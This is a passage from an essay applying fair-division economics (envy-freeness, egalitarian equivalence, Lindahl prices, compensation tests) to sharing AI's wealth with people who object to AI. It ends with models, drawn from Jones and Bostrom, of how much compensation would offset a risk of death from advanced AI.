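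Whether there is more than one such division depends on what is being divided. If it can be divided so that everyone who wants any of it benefits and nobody else is harmed, each person's benefit under equal budgets is unique. It can be found by maximising the product of the benefits of everyone who wants some. Maximising the product favours people who have little. In the first example, moving a small piece of land from someone whose bundle is worth 4 to someone whose bundle is worth 1 would raise the product, which stops rising once everybody has 4.

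If the things to be divided are so unpleasant that everyone has to lose, equal budgets become equal obligations to take on unwanted things, and many divisions can meet them. In one example from Bogomolnaia and colleagues, two people divide three things that both dislike. There are four equal-budget divisions, and the first person's loss ranges from 1 to 2.5 depending on which they use. With six people and five unwanted things, there can be 31 such divisions. Someone then has to choose among them, and Bogomolnaia and colleagues tentatively suggest the one with the largest product of losses, which in the two-person example gives each person a loss of 1.5.

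A region that had to accept noisy data centres and got nothing in return would face this difficulty. If enough money came with them to leave everybody better off, the solution would again be unique, at least in how much each person gained.

How strongly an objector dislikes AI doesn't affect her share. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that the division stays the same if a person lowers her value for an item she wasn't going to receive. An objector who values AI at minus 1,000 gets the same 4 units of land as one who values it at zero. The advantage is that she gains nothing by exaggerating, but someone who thinks AI is an abomination also gets no more than someone who finds it boring.

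An objector might get nothing. Bogomolnaia and colleagues give the example of three people and a single item, which two of them like and the third dislikes. With equal budgets, the two who like it take half each, and the third has nothing to spend her budget on. A government that shared AI wealth only as free computing time would treat objectors this way.

All of this concerns people who dislike having AI themselves. As Velez points out, nearly all work on envy-freeness assumes that people don't care what others receive, so it leaves out anyone who suffers because AI exists.

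### When the wealth is not in a common pot

The example also assumes that everything belongs to everyone at the start, but most land and almost all AI companies already have owners. Even the Sanders bill would pool only AI stock, and no plan for sharing AI wealth would pool land.

Suppose the 80 users start with 4.875 each to spend and the 20 objectors with 0.5 each, at the same prices as before. The users buy all the AI and most of the land, so each user gets 1.125 units of land and each objector gets 0.5. Every objector would now prefer a user's bundle because it contains more land.

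As the wealth gap shrinks, envy disappears before inequality does. If users had 4.6 to spend and objectors 1.6, each user would have 0.85 units of land and each objector 1.6. The users would be almost three times as rich, but no objector would want to swap. Feldman and Weiman's *Envy, Wealth, and Class Hierarchies* examines this relation between wealth and envy. When everyone faces the same prices, a richer person never envies a poorer one, because she could have bought the poorer person's bundle. A poorer person may envy a richer one, depending on what the richer one bought. People who dislike most of what money buys will therefore pass the no-envy test even when they have very little money.

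### When people produce the wealth

People also make the things they divide, and some make more than others. Suppose a programmer who uses AI can produce 10 units of goods in a day, and a day off is worth 6 units to her. A carpenter who refuses AI can produce 2 units in a day, and a day off is worth 4 to him. It is efficient for her to work and him to rest, which gives them 10 units to share.

Because he has the day off, she will envy him unless she gets at least 6 units more than he does. But he will envy her if she gets over 4 units more, so no division satisfies them both. Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proved in 1974 that this can happen, and Thomson stresses that it can happen with very ordinary preferences and technology.

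A suitable division doesn't always exist. Thomson reports that one does if everyone is equally able or has the same preferences. One can also exist if less able people value their time more. If a day off were worth 7 units to the carpenter, the programmer could take 8.25 units and leave him 1.75, and neither would want to swap. An objector who greatly values a life outside the AI economy may therefore be easier to satisfy than one who only mildly prefers it.

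Varian suggested counting the carpenter's envy only if he would still want the programmer's goods if he had to work long enough to match her output. That would take him five days, so his envy wouldn't count and she could keep everything. Pazner objected that this lets talented people keep all the rewards of abilities they were born with.

The opposite approach also puts everyone's working time into the common pot. In the example, the programmer's day would cost 10 units and the carpenter's could cost 2, which is what each could produce, so both would have a budget of 6. The carpenter could buy back his own day and still have 4 units of goods. The programmer couldn't afford hers and would do best to work all day for 6 units, so she would envy him. Dworkin rejected auctioning people's labour partly because he thought it would enslave the talented. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality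 of Resources* (2004) disputes this, arguing that the results depend on details of the auction that Dworkin left open, and that dropping the envy test here leads to an inequality that egalitarians cannot justify.

It also matters why the carpenter produces so little. *Fair allocation with unequal production skills* looks for ways to compensate people for differences in skill, which are not their fault, while holding them responsible for how much they prefer goods to leisure. A carpenter who couldn't learn to use AI would have a claim to compensation. The claim is less clear if he could learn but refuses, because his low output is then a choice. He might answer that his objection to AI is a matter of conscience, not a preference like wanting more leisure.

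If machines eventually did all the work, differences in human ability would no longer matter and this problem would largely go away, but another might remain. Thomson describes a result by Rajiv Vohra that a large fixed cost of production can rule out an efficient, envy-free division even when everyone is equally able. Developing an advanced AI model involves such a cost, since the company has to pay for training before anyone can use the model.

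### Things that nobody can split

In the 100-person example, people could buy land in any quantity, but some goods can't be divided. Suppose a single farm is worth $100,000 to a carpenter and $60,000 to a programmer. Whoever doesn't get it will be envious unless they receive money instead.

The farm has to go to the carpenter, because payments can remove all envy only if reassigning the bundles among the people would not raise their total value. Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved this rule in 2019, and Caragiannis and Ioannidis (2020) explain it in *Computing envy-freeable allocations with limited subsidies*. If the government pays the programmer $60,000, she is as well off as she would be with the farm, and the carpenter still prefers the farm to the money.

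The cost of doing this for a whole society could be large. If nobody values any single item at more than $1 million, then a total of $1 million for every person but one is always enough, and in the worst case that much is necessary. Wu (2026), in *Asymptotic Subsidies for Envy-Free Allocation*, works out what is typical in large groups when people's valuations are random:

- With fewer items than people, the cost is roughly the top value for each person who goes without. For 1,000 people and 200 farms, that would be about $800 million.
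- With exactly one item per person, it is far smaller and grows only with the logarithm of the number of people.
- With exactly two per person, or three, or any larger whole number, it is almost certainly zero.

Adding one farm to a supply of two per person raises the cost back to nearly $1 million per person, because someone gets three and almost everyone else wants compensation. Leaving that farm empty would avoid the expense, but Wu's model requires handing out every item. Wu also draws everyone's valuations from the same distribution, which doesn't describe a society split between people who love AI and people who hate it.

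Sometimes there is no government money and people have to pay one another. In the farm example, the carpenter would have to pay the programmer between $30,000 and $50,000. If he paid less, she would envy him, and if he paid more, he would envy her. If he has only $20,000, no envy-free outcome exists, because giving her the farm wouldn't work either. *Envy-free Allocations with Individual Payments* (Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues, 2026) shows that an envy-free outcome is guaranteed in this situation if each person can pay nearly the full value of the single item they want most, or half of it when there are only two people. With smaller budgets there may be no such outcome, and for large groups it can take a computer impossibly long to determine whether one exists. Objectors who earn little because they stay out of the AI economy could easily have too little to pay their share.

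Payments also prevent envy only among people who want money. Velez notes that if two people care only about which object they get, and want the same one, no payment will stop one of them from envying the other. Two religious communities that both need the same remote valley might be in this position.

### What people think is fair

Even where an envy-free division exists, people may not choose it. In *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) had 204 people at the University of Bonn bargain in pairs or threes over items that were worth different amounts to each of them, and paid them based on what they agreed. About 70% of the outcomes minimized the gap between the bargainers' earnings, while 51% of the outcomes in pairs and 31% of those in threes were envy-free.

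Envy did have some influence. In rounds where the division with the smallest gap left one person envious, 62 of 72 pairs chose it. In otherwise similar rounds where it left nobody envious, 66 of 72 did. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, but it is small compared with the effect of equal earnings.

The results of a questionnaire were more mixed. In *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007), 267 students said how they would divide sets of items, mostly as outsiders with nothing to gain. In one problem, 26% chose a division that gave three people exactly equal benefits, and another 26% chose one that was efficient and envy-free. In another problem, two divisions gave everybody the same benefits but only one was envy-free, and students chose that one more than twice as often. So people seem to care about envy mainly when they can't decide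 based on equality.

Many students were also willing to waste an item. When two people had to share two valuable items and a small extra one, 70% of the students threw the extra one away. This gave the two people benefits of 49 and 48, while the most common alternative gave them 49 and 53. Throwing the item away made the benefits more equal and also removed all envy, so it is unclear which of these the students were aiming for.

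In the society with 20 objectors, equal budgets satisfy both standards, since everyone ends up with 4. With 50 objectors, users get 6 and objectors get 2, but nobody is envious. Giving the objectors more AI wouldn't help them, and they already have all the land. Equalizing the benefits would require leaving two-thirds of the AI unused. The item the students threw away was worth about a twentieth of what they had to divide, so their answers don't show that people would waste so much.

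Equal benefit is also much harder to define outside the laboratory. Herreiner and Puppe could compare their bargainers' benefits because they paid everyone in the same currency. The figures of 6 and 2 measure benefits in land, but a unit of land may benefit a farmer much more than a programmer who wants a bigger garden.

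## What is a fair division when nobody can avoid the technology?

A carpenter who just doesn't want to use AI can take land in place of his share of AI. People who object to living in a world with AI can't avoid it this way, because they live in that world whatever they receive. For them AI is an unavoidable technology, meaning its effects reach everyone, including people who never use it. Economists call something like this a public good if people like it, as with street lighting, and a public bad if they don't, as with polluted air. AI could be a public good for some people and a public bad for others.

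Thomson notes that economists have studied fairness much less for public goods than for private ones. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory for public bads as "strikingly underdeveloped". None of this work deals with AI, so the example below is invented and applies economists' rules to a case they didn't consider.

### An example with ten people

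Ten people can build a technology that would give them $100,000 a year to share. It would also affect them directly, apart from the money. Seven are supporters, who each value having the technology around as much as an extra $5,000 a year. The other three are objectors, who would need $4,000, $12,000 and $25,000 a year to be exactly as well off as if nobody had built it.

Write vᵢ for what the technology's presence is worth to person i, which is negative for an objector, and tᵢ for the payment that person i receives. Compared with a world without the technology, person i's benefit is

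vᵢ + tᵢ.

To test for envy, suppose person i receives person j's payment, tⱼ, instead of her own, tᵢ. She still lives with the technology and feels the same way about it, so her benefit is vᵢ + tⱼ. She envies j if this is more than vᵢ + tᵢ. Since vᵢ cancels out, she envies anyone who receives a larger payment than she does. The division is free of envy only if all the payments are equal.

Thomson gives the same result for economies with public goods and a single private good, such as money. The envy-free divisions are those in which everyone has the same amount of the private good, whatever their preferences. Under this test, an objector's feelings about AI therefore don't affect how much she should get.

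The table compares equal payments with two alternatives. One pays the objectors just enough to cover their losses, which costs 41, and divides the remaining 59 among the supporters. The other gives all ten people the same benefit. The total benefit is 100 + 35 − 41 = 94, so each person gets 9.4. Each cell shows the payment, with the benefit in brackets.

| | Each supporter | Objector who loses 4 | Objector who loses 12 | Objector who loses 25 |
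|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | 10 (+15) | 10 (+6) | 10 (−2) | 10 (−15) |
| Bare compensation | 8.43 (+13.43) | 4 (0) | 12 (0) | 25 (0) |
| Equal benefits | 4.4 (+9.4) | 13.4 (+9.4) | 21.4 (+9.4) | 34.4 (+9.4) |

Equal payments are envy-free but leave two people worse off than if nobody had built the technology. Bare compensation leaves nobody worse off, but the supporters envy the objectors who receive 12 and 25, and the mildest objector, who receives only 4, envies all nine other people. Equal benefits produce more envy among the supporters, since they receive 4.4 each while objectors receive up to 34.4.

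A supporter who envies an objector wants the payment without the loss it is meant to cover, much as an uninjured person might want an accident victim's settlement. Many people would not think this envy makes the settlement unfair. But an objector's loss is harder to verify than a broken leg, because supporters would have to take her word for how much she minds living with AI.

### When can payments leave everyone unharmed?

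Equal payments leave nobody worse off only if the largest loss is no more than the average payment. In the example, the average payment is 10 and the largest loss is 25. Full compensation is possible whenever total gains cover total losses, which is a much easier condition to meet. The gains are 135 if we count the 35 that supporters get from the technology itself, and the losses are 41. If nobody is willing to tax supporters for enjoying the technology, only the 100 in money is available, but that still covers the losses.

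The difference grows with the size of the society. The Sanders bill would pay each American about $1,030 a year, so anyone who lost $2,000 a year would still end up worse off. Suppose that one American in ten lost $10,000 a year, like the truck driver, and nobody else lost anything. Compensating all of them would cost about $340 billion a year, slightly less than the $350 billion that the fund would pay out. The fund could therefore cover every loss, but equal payments to all Americans would leave those who lost income about $9,000 a year worse off.

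Some losses are too large for the supporters to cover. If the strongest objector in the group of ten lost 200 instead of 25, the objectors' losses would total 216. Even if the supporters gave up the whole 100 and paid another 5 each, which is what they value having the technology at, the objectors would still be 81 short. Full compensation is impossible once the strongest objector's loss exceeds 119.

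Equal payments of 10 would still be envy-free, even though they would leave the strongest objector 190 worse off.

### Whether to build it at all

That outcome passes the test for envy because each person compares their share only with what others receive, given that the technology exists, and not with what they would have in a world without it. There would also be no envy if the group didn't build the technology and everyone received nothing, so the group can't use the test to decide whether to build it.

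When people can pay one another, the efficient choice is the one with the larger total benefit, so building is efficient if the strongest objector loses 25 but not if she loses 200. But this is the weak compensation test, which doesn't require the winners to pay anything. In the original example, no outcome is at once efficient, envy-free and harmless to everyone. Building with equal payments harms two people, building with larger payments for objectors causes envy, and not building gives up a benefit of 94.

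This conflict also arises with ordinary public goods. One minimum guarantee Thomson discusses is that each person should be at least as well off as they would be with an equal share of the private goods and no public good. Even when a public good is produced efficiently, there may be no envy-free way to pay for it that meets this guarantee. For instance, a person who barely cares about street lighting loses out if everyone pays the same for it.

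### Egalitarian equivalence

Pazner and Schmeidler (1978), in *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations*, proposed a different way of treating people equally when their tastes differ. A division is egalitarian-equivalent if there is a single "reference bundle" that each person would find exactly as good as their own share. The reference bundle is only used to measure how well each person has done, so nobody has to receive it.

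In the example, one reference bundle is 9.4 in money and no technology. Everyone would find this as good as the equal-benefits division, in which the strongest objector gets 34.4 and loses 25. Thomson reports that Sato argued in 1985 for a money-only reference bundle. The amount is what each person would need, in a world without the public good, to be as well off as they are with it.

But the reference bundle could also contain the technology. If it consists of the technology and 10 in money, the division that everyone finds exactly as good as that bundle pays everyone 10. Under egalitarian equivalence, the strongest objector can therefore receive either 34.4 or 10, depending on the reference bundle. Choosing that bundle raises the same problem as choosing a baseline.

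One compromise is to give both worlds equal weight. Moulin (1987), in *The Pure Compensation Problem*, studies a choice between two options when people can pay one another. One of the rules divides any surplus above people's average benefit equally. Suppose building comes with equal payments of 10, and we average each person's benefit over the two worlds. The average is 7.5 for each supporter, and 3, −1 and −7.5 for the objectors. These averages add up to 47. The total benefit is 94, so another 47 is left to divide, or 4.7 each. Each supporter ends up with 12.2, and the objectors with 7.7, 3.7 and −2.8.

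The strongest objector is now slightly worse off than in a world without the technology, but much better off than with equal payments. The rule treats her as if the group had tossed a coin over whether to build. She might object that she never agreed to a coin toss, and a supporter might object that building should not have been in doubt. *Agreement, separability, and other axioms for quasi-linear social choice problems* examines a family of such rules, which all share the surplus above some reference level equally and differ only in how they set that level.

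Moulin (1987), in *Egalitarian-Equivalent Cost Sharing of a Public Good*, measures a person's benefit as the amount of the public good that would make them equally well off if they got it free. This suits parks and street lighting, but it fails for objectors. If a payment leaves an objector better off than before, no amount of free AI could match it, because any amount of AI makes her worse off.

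### For and against equal benefits

One argument for equal benefits is that they give everyone a reason to make the technology less objectionable. Suppose the group could spend 5 to halve the largest loss, perhaps by moving a noisy data centre. Under equal payments, everyone would then receive 9.5 instead of 10. The strongest objector would be 12 better off, but the other nine would each lose 0.5 and would probably vote against spending the money. Under equal benefits, everyone's benefit would rise from 9.4 to 10.15, so all ten would vote for it.

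In a more formal argument, Gines and Marhuenda show that if people can pay one another, equal benefits follow from three conditions: efficiency, treating identical people identically, and a form of solidarity in which nobody becomes worse off because some people come to value a public good more. Equal payments can violate solidarity. Suppose the strongest objector would lose 200, so the group decides not to build. The technology's value to each of the seven supporters then rises from 5 to 17. The total benefit of building rises from −81 to 3, so building becomes efficient. With equal payments, the strongest objector would lose 190 because other people had changed their minds. With equal benefits, she would gain 0.3 like everyone else.

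Prices can lead to the same result. The economist Erik Lindahl suggested charging each person for a public good according to what it is worth to them. In the example, the supporters would pay 5 each and the objectors would receive 4, 12 and 25. That would leave 94 of the original 100, and sharing it equally would make everyone 9.4 better off. Laurent-Lucchetti and Leroux, in *Lindahl prices solve the NIMBY problem*, recommend such prices for prisons and waste sites, which benefit every community but harm the one that hosts them. They show that only these prices satisfy a set of properties chosen for this problem. AI may be a harder case, because an objector can live with all the disadvantages and see no benefit.

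The main argument against equal benefits is that objectors would profit from their objections. Thomson describes an upper limit, proposed by Hervé Moulin in 1992, under which nobody should do better than they would in a society of people exactly like themselves. Ten supporters would build the technology and benefit by 15 each. Ten people like the mildest objector would also build it and benefit by 6 each, because each would receive 10 and lose 4. People like the other two objectors would not build it, so their limit is zero.

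Equal benefits exceed this limit for all three objectors, while bare compensation and equal payments stay within it. To respect the limit and leave nobody worse off, the group must pay the two stronger objectors exactly 12 and 25. The mildest objector can then receive anything from 4 to 10, and the supporters between 7.57 and 8.43 each. An objector who accepts the limit agrees that she shouldn't profit from living among people who want what she dislikes. An objector might reply that the supporters profit from living with her, since without her consent they would have nothing to share.

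Other economists would have the group make the efficient choice with no payments between winners and losers. Moulin calls this the "laissez-faire" rule and contrasts it with the egalitarian rule. Its effect on objectors depends on who owns the 100. If all ten people own it equally, the result is the same as with equal payments. If a company outside the group owns it, the supporters gain 5 each and the objectors bear their losses in full, which is closer to how most technologies have been introduced.

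### People who care about what others have

So far, each person has cared about the technology and their own payment. A person may also care what other people receive, and economists call effects of this kind externalities. Velez examines whether Foley's test still makes sense in such cases and concludes that it does, if people consider the whole situation after a swap and not just their own new bundle. *The Complexity of Fair Division of Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2023) uses the same definition for items that nobody can split. If π describes who gets what, person i does not envy person j when

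Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π with i and j swapped),

where Vᵢ is the value that i places on the whole division, including what everyone else has.

In the ten-person example, this test still leads to equal payments. It takes into account the harm to an objector who suffers because her neighbours use AI, but it doesn't help her much. If she swaps with one of them, she becomes a user and the neighbour stops being one. The number of users stays the same, so she never compares her situation with one in which fewer people use AI.

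Velez proves that a division that passes the test exists if everyone receives one item and some money, nearly everyone cares enough about money, there is enough of it, and nobody cares which of the others has which item. If people do care who has what, there may be no solution, as in this version of Velez's example. Three people share an AI assistant, two worthless items and some money. Clara cares only about money. Ben values the assistant at 1. His mother, Ann, would be 2 worse off if he had it, but doesn't mind if Clara does.

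Clara must get at least as much money as anyone else, or she would want to swap. Ann must get as much as Clara, because swapping with Clara would not change what Ben has. Ben must then have the assistant, or he would want to swap with whoever has it. He can't have more than 1 less than Ann in money, or he would want to swap with her. But then Ann would want to swap with him, because she would give up at most 1 in money and avoid a loss of 2 by taking the assistant away from him. So somebody always wants to swap, however much money there is. People who object to AI in the hands of a particular company or government could create the same difficulty.

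Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed a version of the test that does involve other worlds. In Velez's description, each person compares a world in which everyone has her bundle with one in which everyone has somebody else's. If payments are equal, an objector who doesn't use AI would prefer a world in which nobody uses it, and a user would prefer one in which everybody does, so neither is envious in Kolm's sense. But the objector actually lives among users, and the test doesn't count what she loses as a result. Velez rejects the test for other reasons, mainly that it doesn't give people equal opportunities.

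### Leaving, and refusing consent

For private goods, economists also test whether any group would do better to take its proportional share and leave. If none would, the division is in the "core". In the ten-person example, the three objectors could leave with 30 of the 100, but the technology would still do them 41 worth of harm in total. Cookson and colleagues explain that this test makes little sense for public bads, because whatever a group chooses also affects people outside it. They study decisions made by lottery, with no money changing hands, and propose two replacements for the core. Their version of Lindahl's approach satisfies both in some cases, but in others it can treat people quite unfairly.

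Objectors who can't avoid a technology might still be able to veto it. Athanasiou and Valletta (2023), in *Binary public decisions with a status quo*, consider a group that can keep things as they are or adopt a reform that affects everyone. They look for procedures that leave nobody worse off and give nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. The procedures that no other such procedure improves on all set each person's payment in advance and adopt the reform only if everyone accepts. The only one that treats everyone alike requires a unanimous vote and makes no side payments.

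If building comes with equal shares of 10, two of the ten people would vote no and the group would lose a benefit of 94. Larger payments fixed in advance could win over both, but would cost the other eight at least 17. The group would also have to decide who gets the extra money without relying on what people say about their own losses.

Requiring a unanimous vote also favours whatever already exists. Before anyone builds the technology, a single objector can keep it out, even if the other nine would pay her generously to accept it. Once it is running, a single supporter can block its removal.

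## How much money would it take to compensate an objector?

In the example with ten people, everyone knew how much money would make up for each objector's loss. In practice somebody has to find out that amount, and for some objectors there may not be one. Economists have also disagreed about whether anyone needs to pay the money once the amount is known.

### Winners who could pay and winners who do

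In 1939, the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed the weak compensation test, which a change passes if the winners could afford to compensate the losers, even if they never pay. The truck driver's case passed this test while he was still $10,000 short. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of its grain tariffs, which hurt landlords and helped people who bought bread. He thought politicians should decide whether to compensate the landlords. John Hicks suggested a similar test, which a change passes if the losers could not afford to bribe the winners to give it up.

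The usual defence of Kaldor's test is that a country makes many changes, and people who lose from one will gain from another. This is more plausible for tariffs than for transformative AI, which could determine how well off an objector is for the rest of her life.

The test also has a logical flaw. Tibor Scitovsky pointed out in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass. Suppose a farmer has two fields and an engineer has one robot. A factory on one of the fields would make a second robot for the engineer. Each would most like to have one field and one robot. Otherwise, the farmer prefers two fields to one, and the engineer prefers two robots to one, and one robot to one field.

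| | Farmer has | Engineer has |
|---|---|---|
| No factory | 2 fields | 1 robot |
| Factory, no payment | 1 field | 2 robots |
| Factory, and the engineer gives the farmer a robot | 1 field, 1 robot | 1 robot |
| Factory removed, and the farmer gives the engineer a field | 1 field | 1 field, 1 robot |

Building the factory passes Kaldor's test because the engineer could give the farmer the new robot, which would leave the farmer better off than at the start and the engineer no worse off. But if the engineer keeps the robot, removing the factory also passes, because the farmer could give the engineer the recovered field, which would leave the engineer better off than with two robots and the farmer no worse off. Building the factory, removing it and building it again would therefore each pass the test.

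The factory fails Hicks's test because the farmer could have persuaded the engineer not to build it by offering a field. Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes both tests. In this case, that rules out both building the factory and removing one that already exists.

The cycle ends when compensation is actually paid. Once the farmer has the robot, no other division of the two fields and the robot would leave both people at least as well off as they are now. An AI company that could compensate objectors but doesn't cannot use this argument against people who want to undo what it has built.

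### Paying to stop AI or accepting money to live with it

If the winners do intend to pay, they could ask an objector how much she would accept to live with AI, or how much she would pay to be rid of it. Economists call the first amount her willingness to accept and the second her willingness to pay, which is usually much smaller.

*Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) cites a well-known experiment in which the median owner of a coffee mug wanted $7.12 to part with it and the median buyer offered $2.87. An early review of many kinds of goods found that people demanded, on average, around seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. A later review, *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014), put the average ratio at 3.28, with about 5 for health and safety and over 6 for the environment.

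Tunçel and Hammitt found that the gap between what people would accept to give something up and what they would pay for it is smaller for ordinary private goods than for public ones. It is also smaller when people have experience valuing the good in a market, when the study gives them a reason to answer truthfully, and in more recent studies. People have no market experience of valuing a world without AI, so the gap for objectors could easily be at the high end.

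Part of the explanation is that people can't pay more than they have, but can ask for any amount. A carpenter who earns $30,000 a year might need $20,000 a year to put up with AI and still be unable to offer more than $2,000 to prevent it. It also matters whether money can buy a substitute for what someone loses, as it can for a mug but not for a world without AI.

Many economists add that losses hurt more than equal gains please. Charles-Cadogan notes a recent challenge to this idea from large representative samples, in which people who disliked losing money in gambles were no more likely than others to overvalue what they owned. Another theory holds that people ask for more when they are unsure what a thing is worth to them, to avoid a trade they might regret. Such caution seems reasonable with transformative AI, since nobody can predict its effects.

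Whether AI goes ahead can depend on whether objectors are asked how much they would pay to prevent it or how much they would need to accept it. Suppose AI would earn everyone else $200 billion a year, and 34 million Americans, one in ten, would each pay $3,000 a year to keep it out of their world. Together the objectors could offer $102 billion, which is less than everyone else would gain from AI. But if the average ratio of 3.28 between the two amounts applied to them, they would need $9,840 each to accept AI, or about $335 billion, which is more than everyone else could pay from those gains.

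If objectors have a right to a world without AI, it doesn't go ahead, because the others can't afford to buy them out. If companies have a right to build AI, it does go ahead, because the objectors can't afford to buy the companies out. The outcome differs even though everyone wants the same things in both cases. An official who asks objectors what they would pay to stop AI therefore assumes that the companies hold the right, while one who asks what they would accept to allow it assumes that the objectors do.

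### The price of a risk of death

Losses of income or quiet are familiar, but people who fear a catastrophe would be accepting money in exchange for a risk of their own death. Under common economic assumptions, no amount of money is enough to compensate them once that risk is large.

Suppose AI brings a single risk of death, p, and makes everyone who survives it richer for the rest of their lives. Let c be a person's yearly consumption, with today's level equal to 1, and let u(c) be how good a year of life is at that level. Death counts as zero. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and g measures how quickly its value falls:

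u′(c) = c⁻ᵍ.

If g is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If g is 2 it is worth a quarter as much, and if g is 3, an eighth. Whenever g is above 1, the benefits of getting richer add up to a finite total, so a year of life can never be better than some maximum, M:

u(c) = M − 1/((g − 1)cᵍ⁻¹).

The other ingredient is v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts a year of life in the United States at around $250,000 and yearly consumption at around $40,000, which makes v about 6. At today's consumption an extra unit is worth exactly 1, so u(1) is simply v. Putting c = 1 into the formula then gives

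M = v + 1/(g − 1).

With unlimited wealth, a survivor's life reaches M. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p)M is at least v, which means that p can be at most 1 − v/M. Substituting for M gives the ceiling:

p ≤ 1/(1 + v(g − 1)).

With v = 6, the ceiling is 1/7 (14.3%) if g is 2 and 1/13 (7.7%) if g is 3. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is above the ceiling should refuse any amount of money.

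If g is exactly 1, the value of a year is v plus the natural logarithm of consumption. The logarithm grows slowly but has no upper limit, so enough money can justify any risk short of certain death. A tenfold rise in consumption raises the value of a year from 6 to 8.3, which justifies a risk of 1 − 6/8.3, or 27.7%.

The same equations give the yearly payment, for life, that would just compensate someone who now consumes $40,000 a year.

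| Risk of death | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,500 | $2,600 | $2,700 |
| 5% | $14,900 | $18,500 | $25,900 |
| 10% | $37,900 | $80,000 | No sum is enough |
| 14% | $66,200 | $1.7 million | No sum is enough |
| 20% | $139,300 | No sum is enough | No sum is enough |

How fast money loses its value hardly matters for small risks. The $1,030 a year from the Sanders bill would compensate for a risk of about 0.4% in all three columns. For larger risks, g matters a great deal, but nobody can look up the right value for a particular objector.

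People's ceilings also fall as they get richer, because they have more to lose and less to gain. If g is 2, the ceiling is 28.6% for someone who consumes half as much as the average American and 7.1% for someone who consumes twice the average. Paying an objector to accept one risk therefore makes it harder to compensate them for the next.

### What changes if AI also lengthens life

Jones asked what risks society as a whole should take, and did not discuss objectors. In the simplest version of the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it is used. If g is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for becoming 55 times richer. If g is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society shouldn't start using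 the AI at either value of g.

A second version, closer to the calculation above, has a single risk at the start. Its ceilings are lower because the economy would have grown by 2% a year without AI, and people risk losing that future too. With unlimited wealth, the ceiling is 7.1% for g = 2, half the earlier 14.3%, and 2.6% for g = 3. If growth without AI were zero, Jones's formula would reduce to the one derived here. An objector who expects a good life without AI therefore needs more compensation than one who expects things to stay as they are.

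The largest risk worth taking is much larger if AI lengthens people's lives. The table shows that risk in Jones's second version if AI leaves death rates unchanged, and if it halves them, which raises the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years.

| | Death rates unchanged | Death rates halved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, g = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 10% growth, g = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited wealth, g = 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% |
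| Unlimited wealth, g = 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Each extra dollar helps a person less than the last, but extra years of life are in the same units as the years the gamble puts at risk. Medicine could therefore compensate many fearful objectors whom no amount of money would satisfy. It would not compensate a monk who refuses AI-developed treatments, so his ceiling would stay in the left-hand column.

These figures depend on how much weight people give to the future. If they give it more, the ceilings fall towards zero when AI doesn't lengthen life, because extinction would destroy so much, but can rise above 90% when AI halves death rates. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of one person in ten. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, which would justify more caution.

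A follow-up paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), starts from the $10 million value that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. In most of the cases Jones tries, it would be worth spending at least 1% of national output every year on making AI safer, even if the welfare of future generations were given no weight.

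That $100,000 is an estimate of what people would pay to avoid the risk. If they wanted five times as much to accept it, as in the studies of health and safety, the figure would be $500,000. Even at $100,000, compensating 340 million Americans for a 1% risk would cost $34 trillion, more than twice what all the companies covered by the Sanders bill are worth.

### Risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest case for accepting large risks, considering only people alive today. Bostrom compares building advanced AI to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now living will eventually die. Opponents often compare it to Russian roulette instead.

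Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, giving them about 1,400 years. Building it then raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. But few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left, so Bostrom also considers models in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. Applied to the simple choice above, the rate that Bostrom takes from health research lowers 97% only to about 93%.

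The paper is mostly about when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it fully. Old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young, comfortable people would. If objectors delayed the technology, a dying patient could ask them for compensation, and whether they owed her any would again depend on who held the right.

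In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the calculation leaves out most of what people want. Someone may care about generations not yet born, or about humanity surviving at all. He thinks most ordinary people, if asked, wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

This is a serious problem for using the 97% figure to decide what objectors are owed. Compensation has to leave people no worse off by their own judgement, and a gain in life expectancy doesn't show that it has done so. The figure also doesn't show who gains. Bostrom notes that the risk could stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a technology certain to kill 96% of humanity would pass the life-expectancy test if the survivors lived 1,400 years, even though they could not compensate the dead.

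Bostrom says the analysis in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter expected people to quote it to argue for speed anyway.

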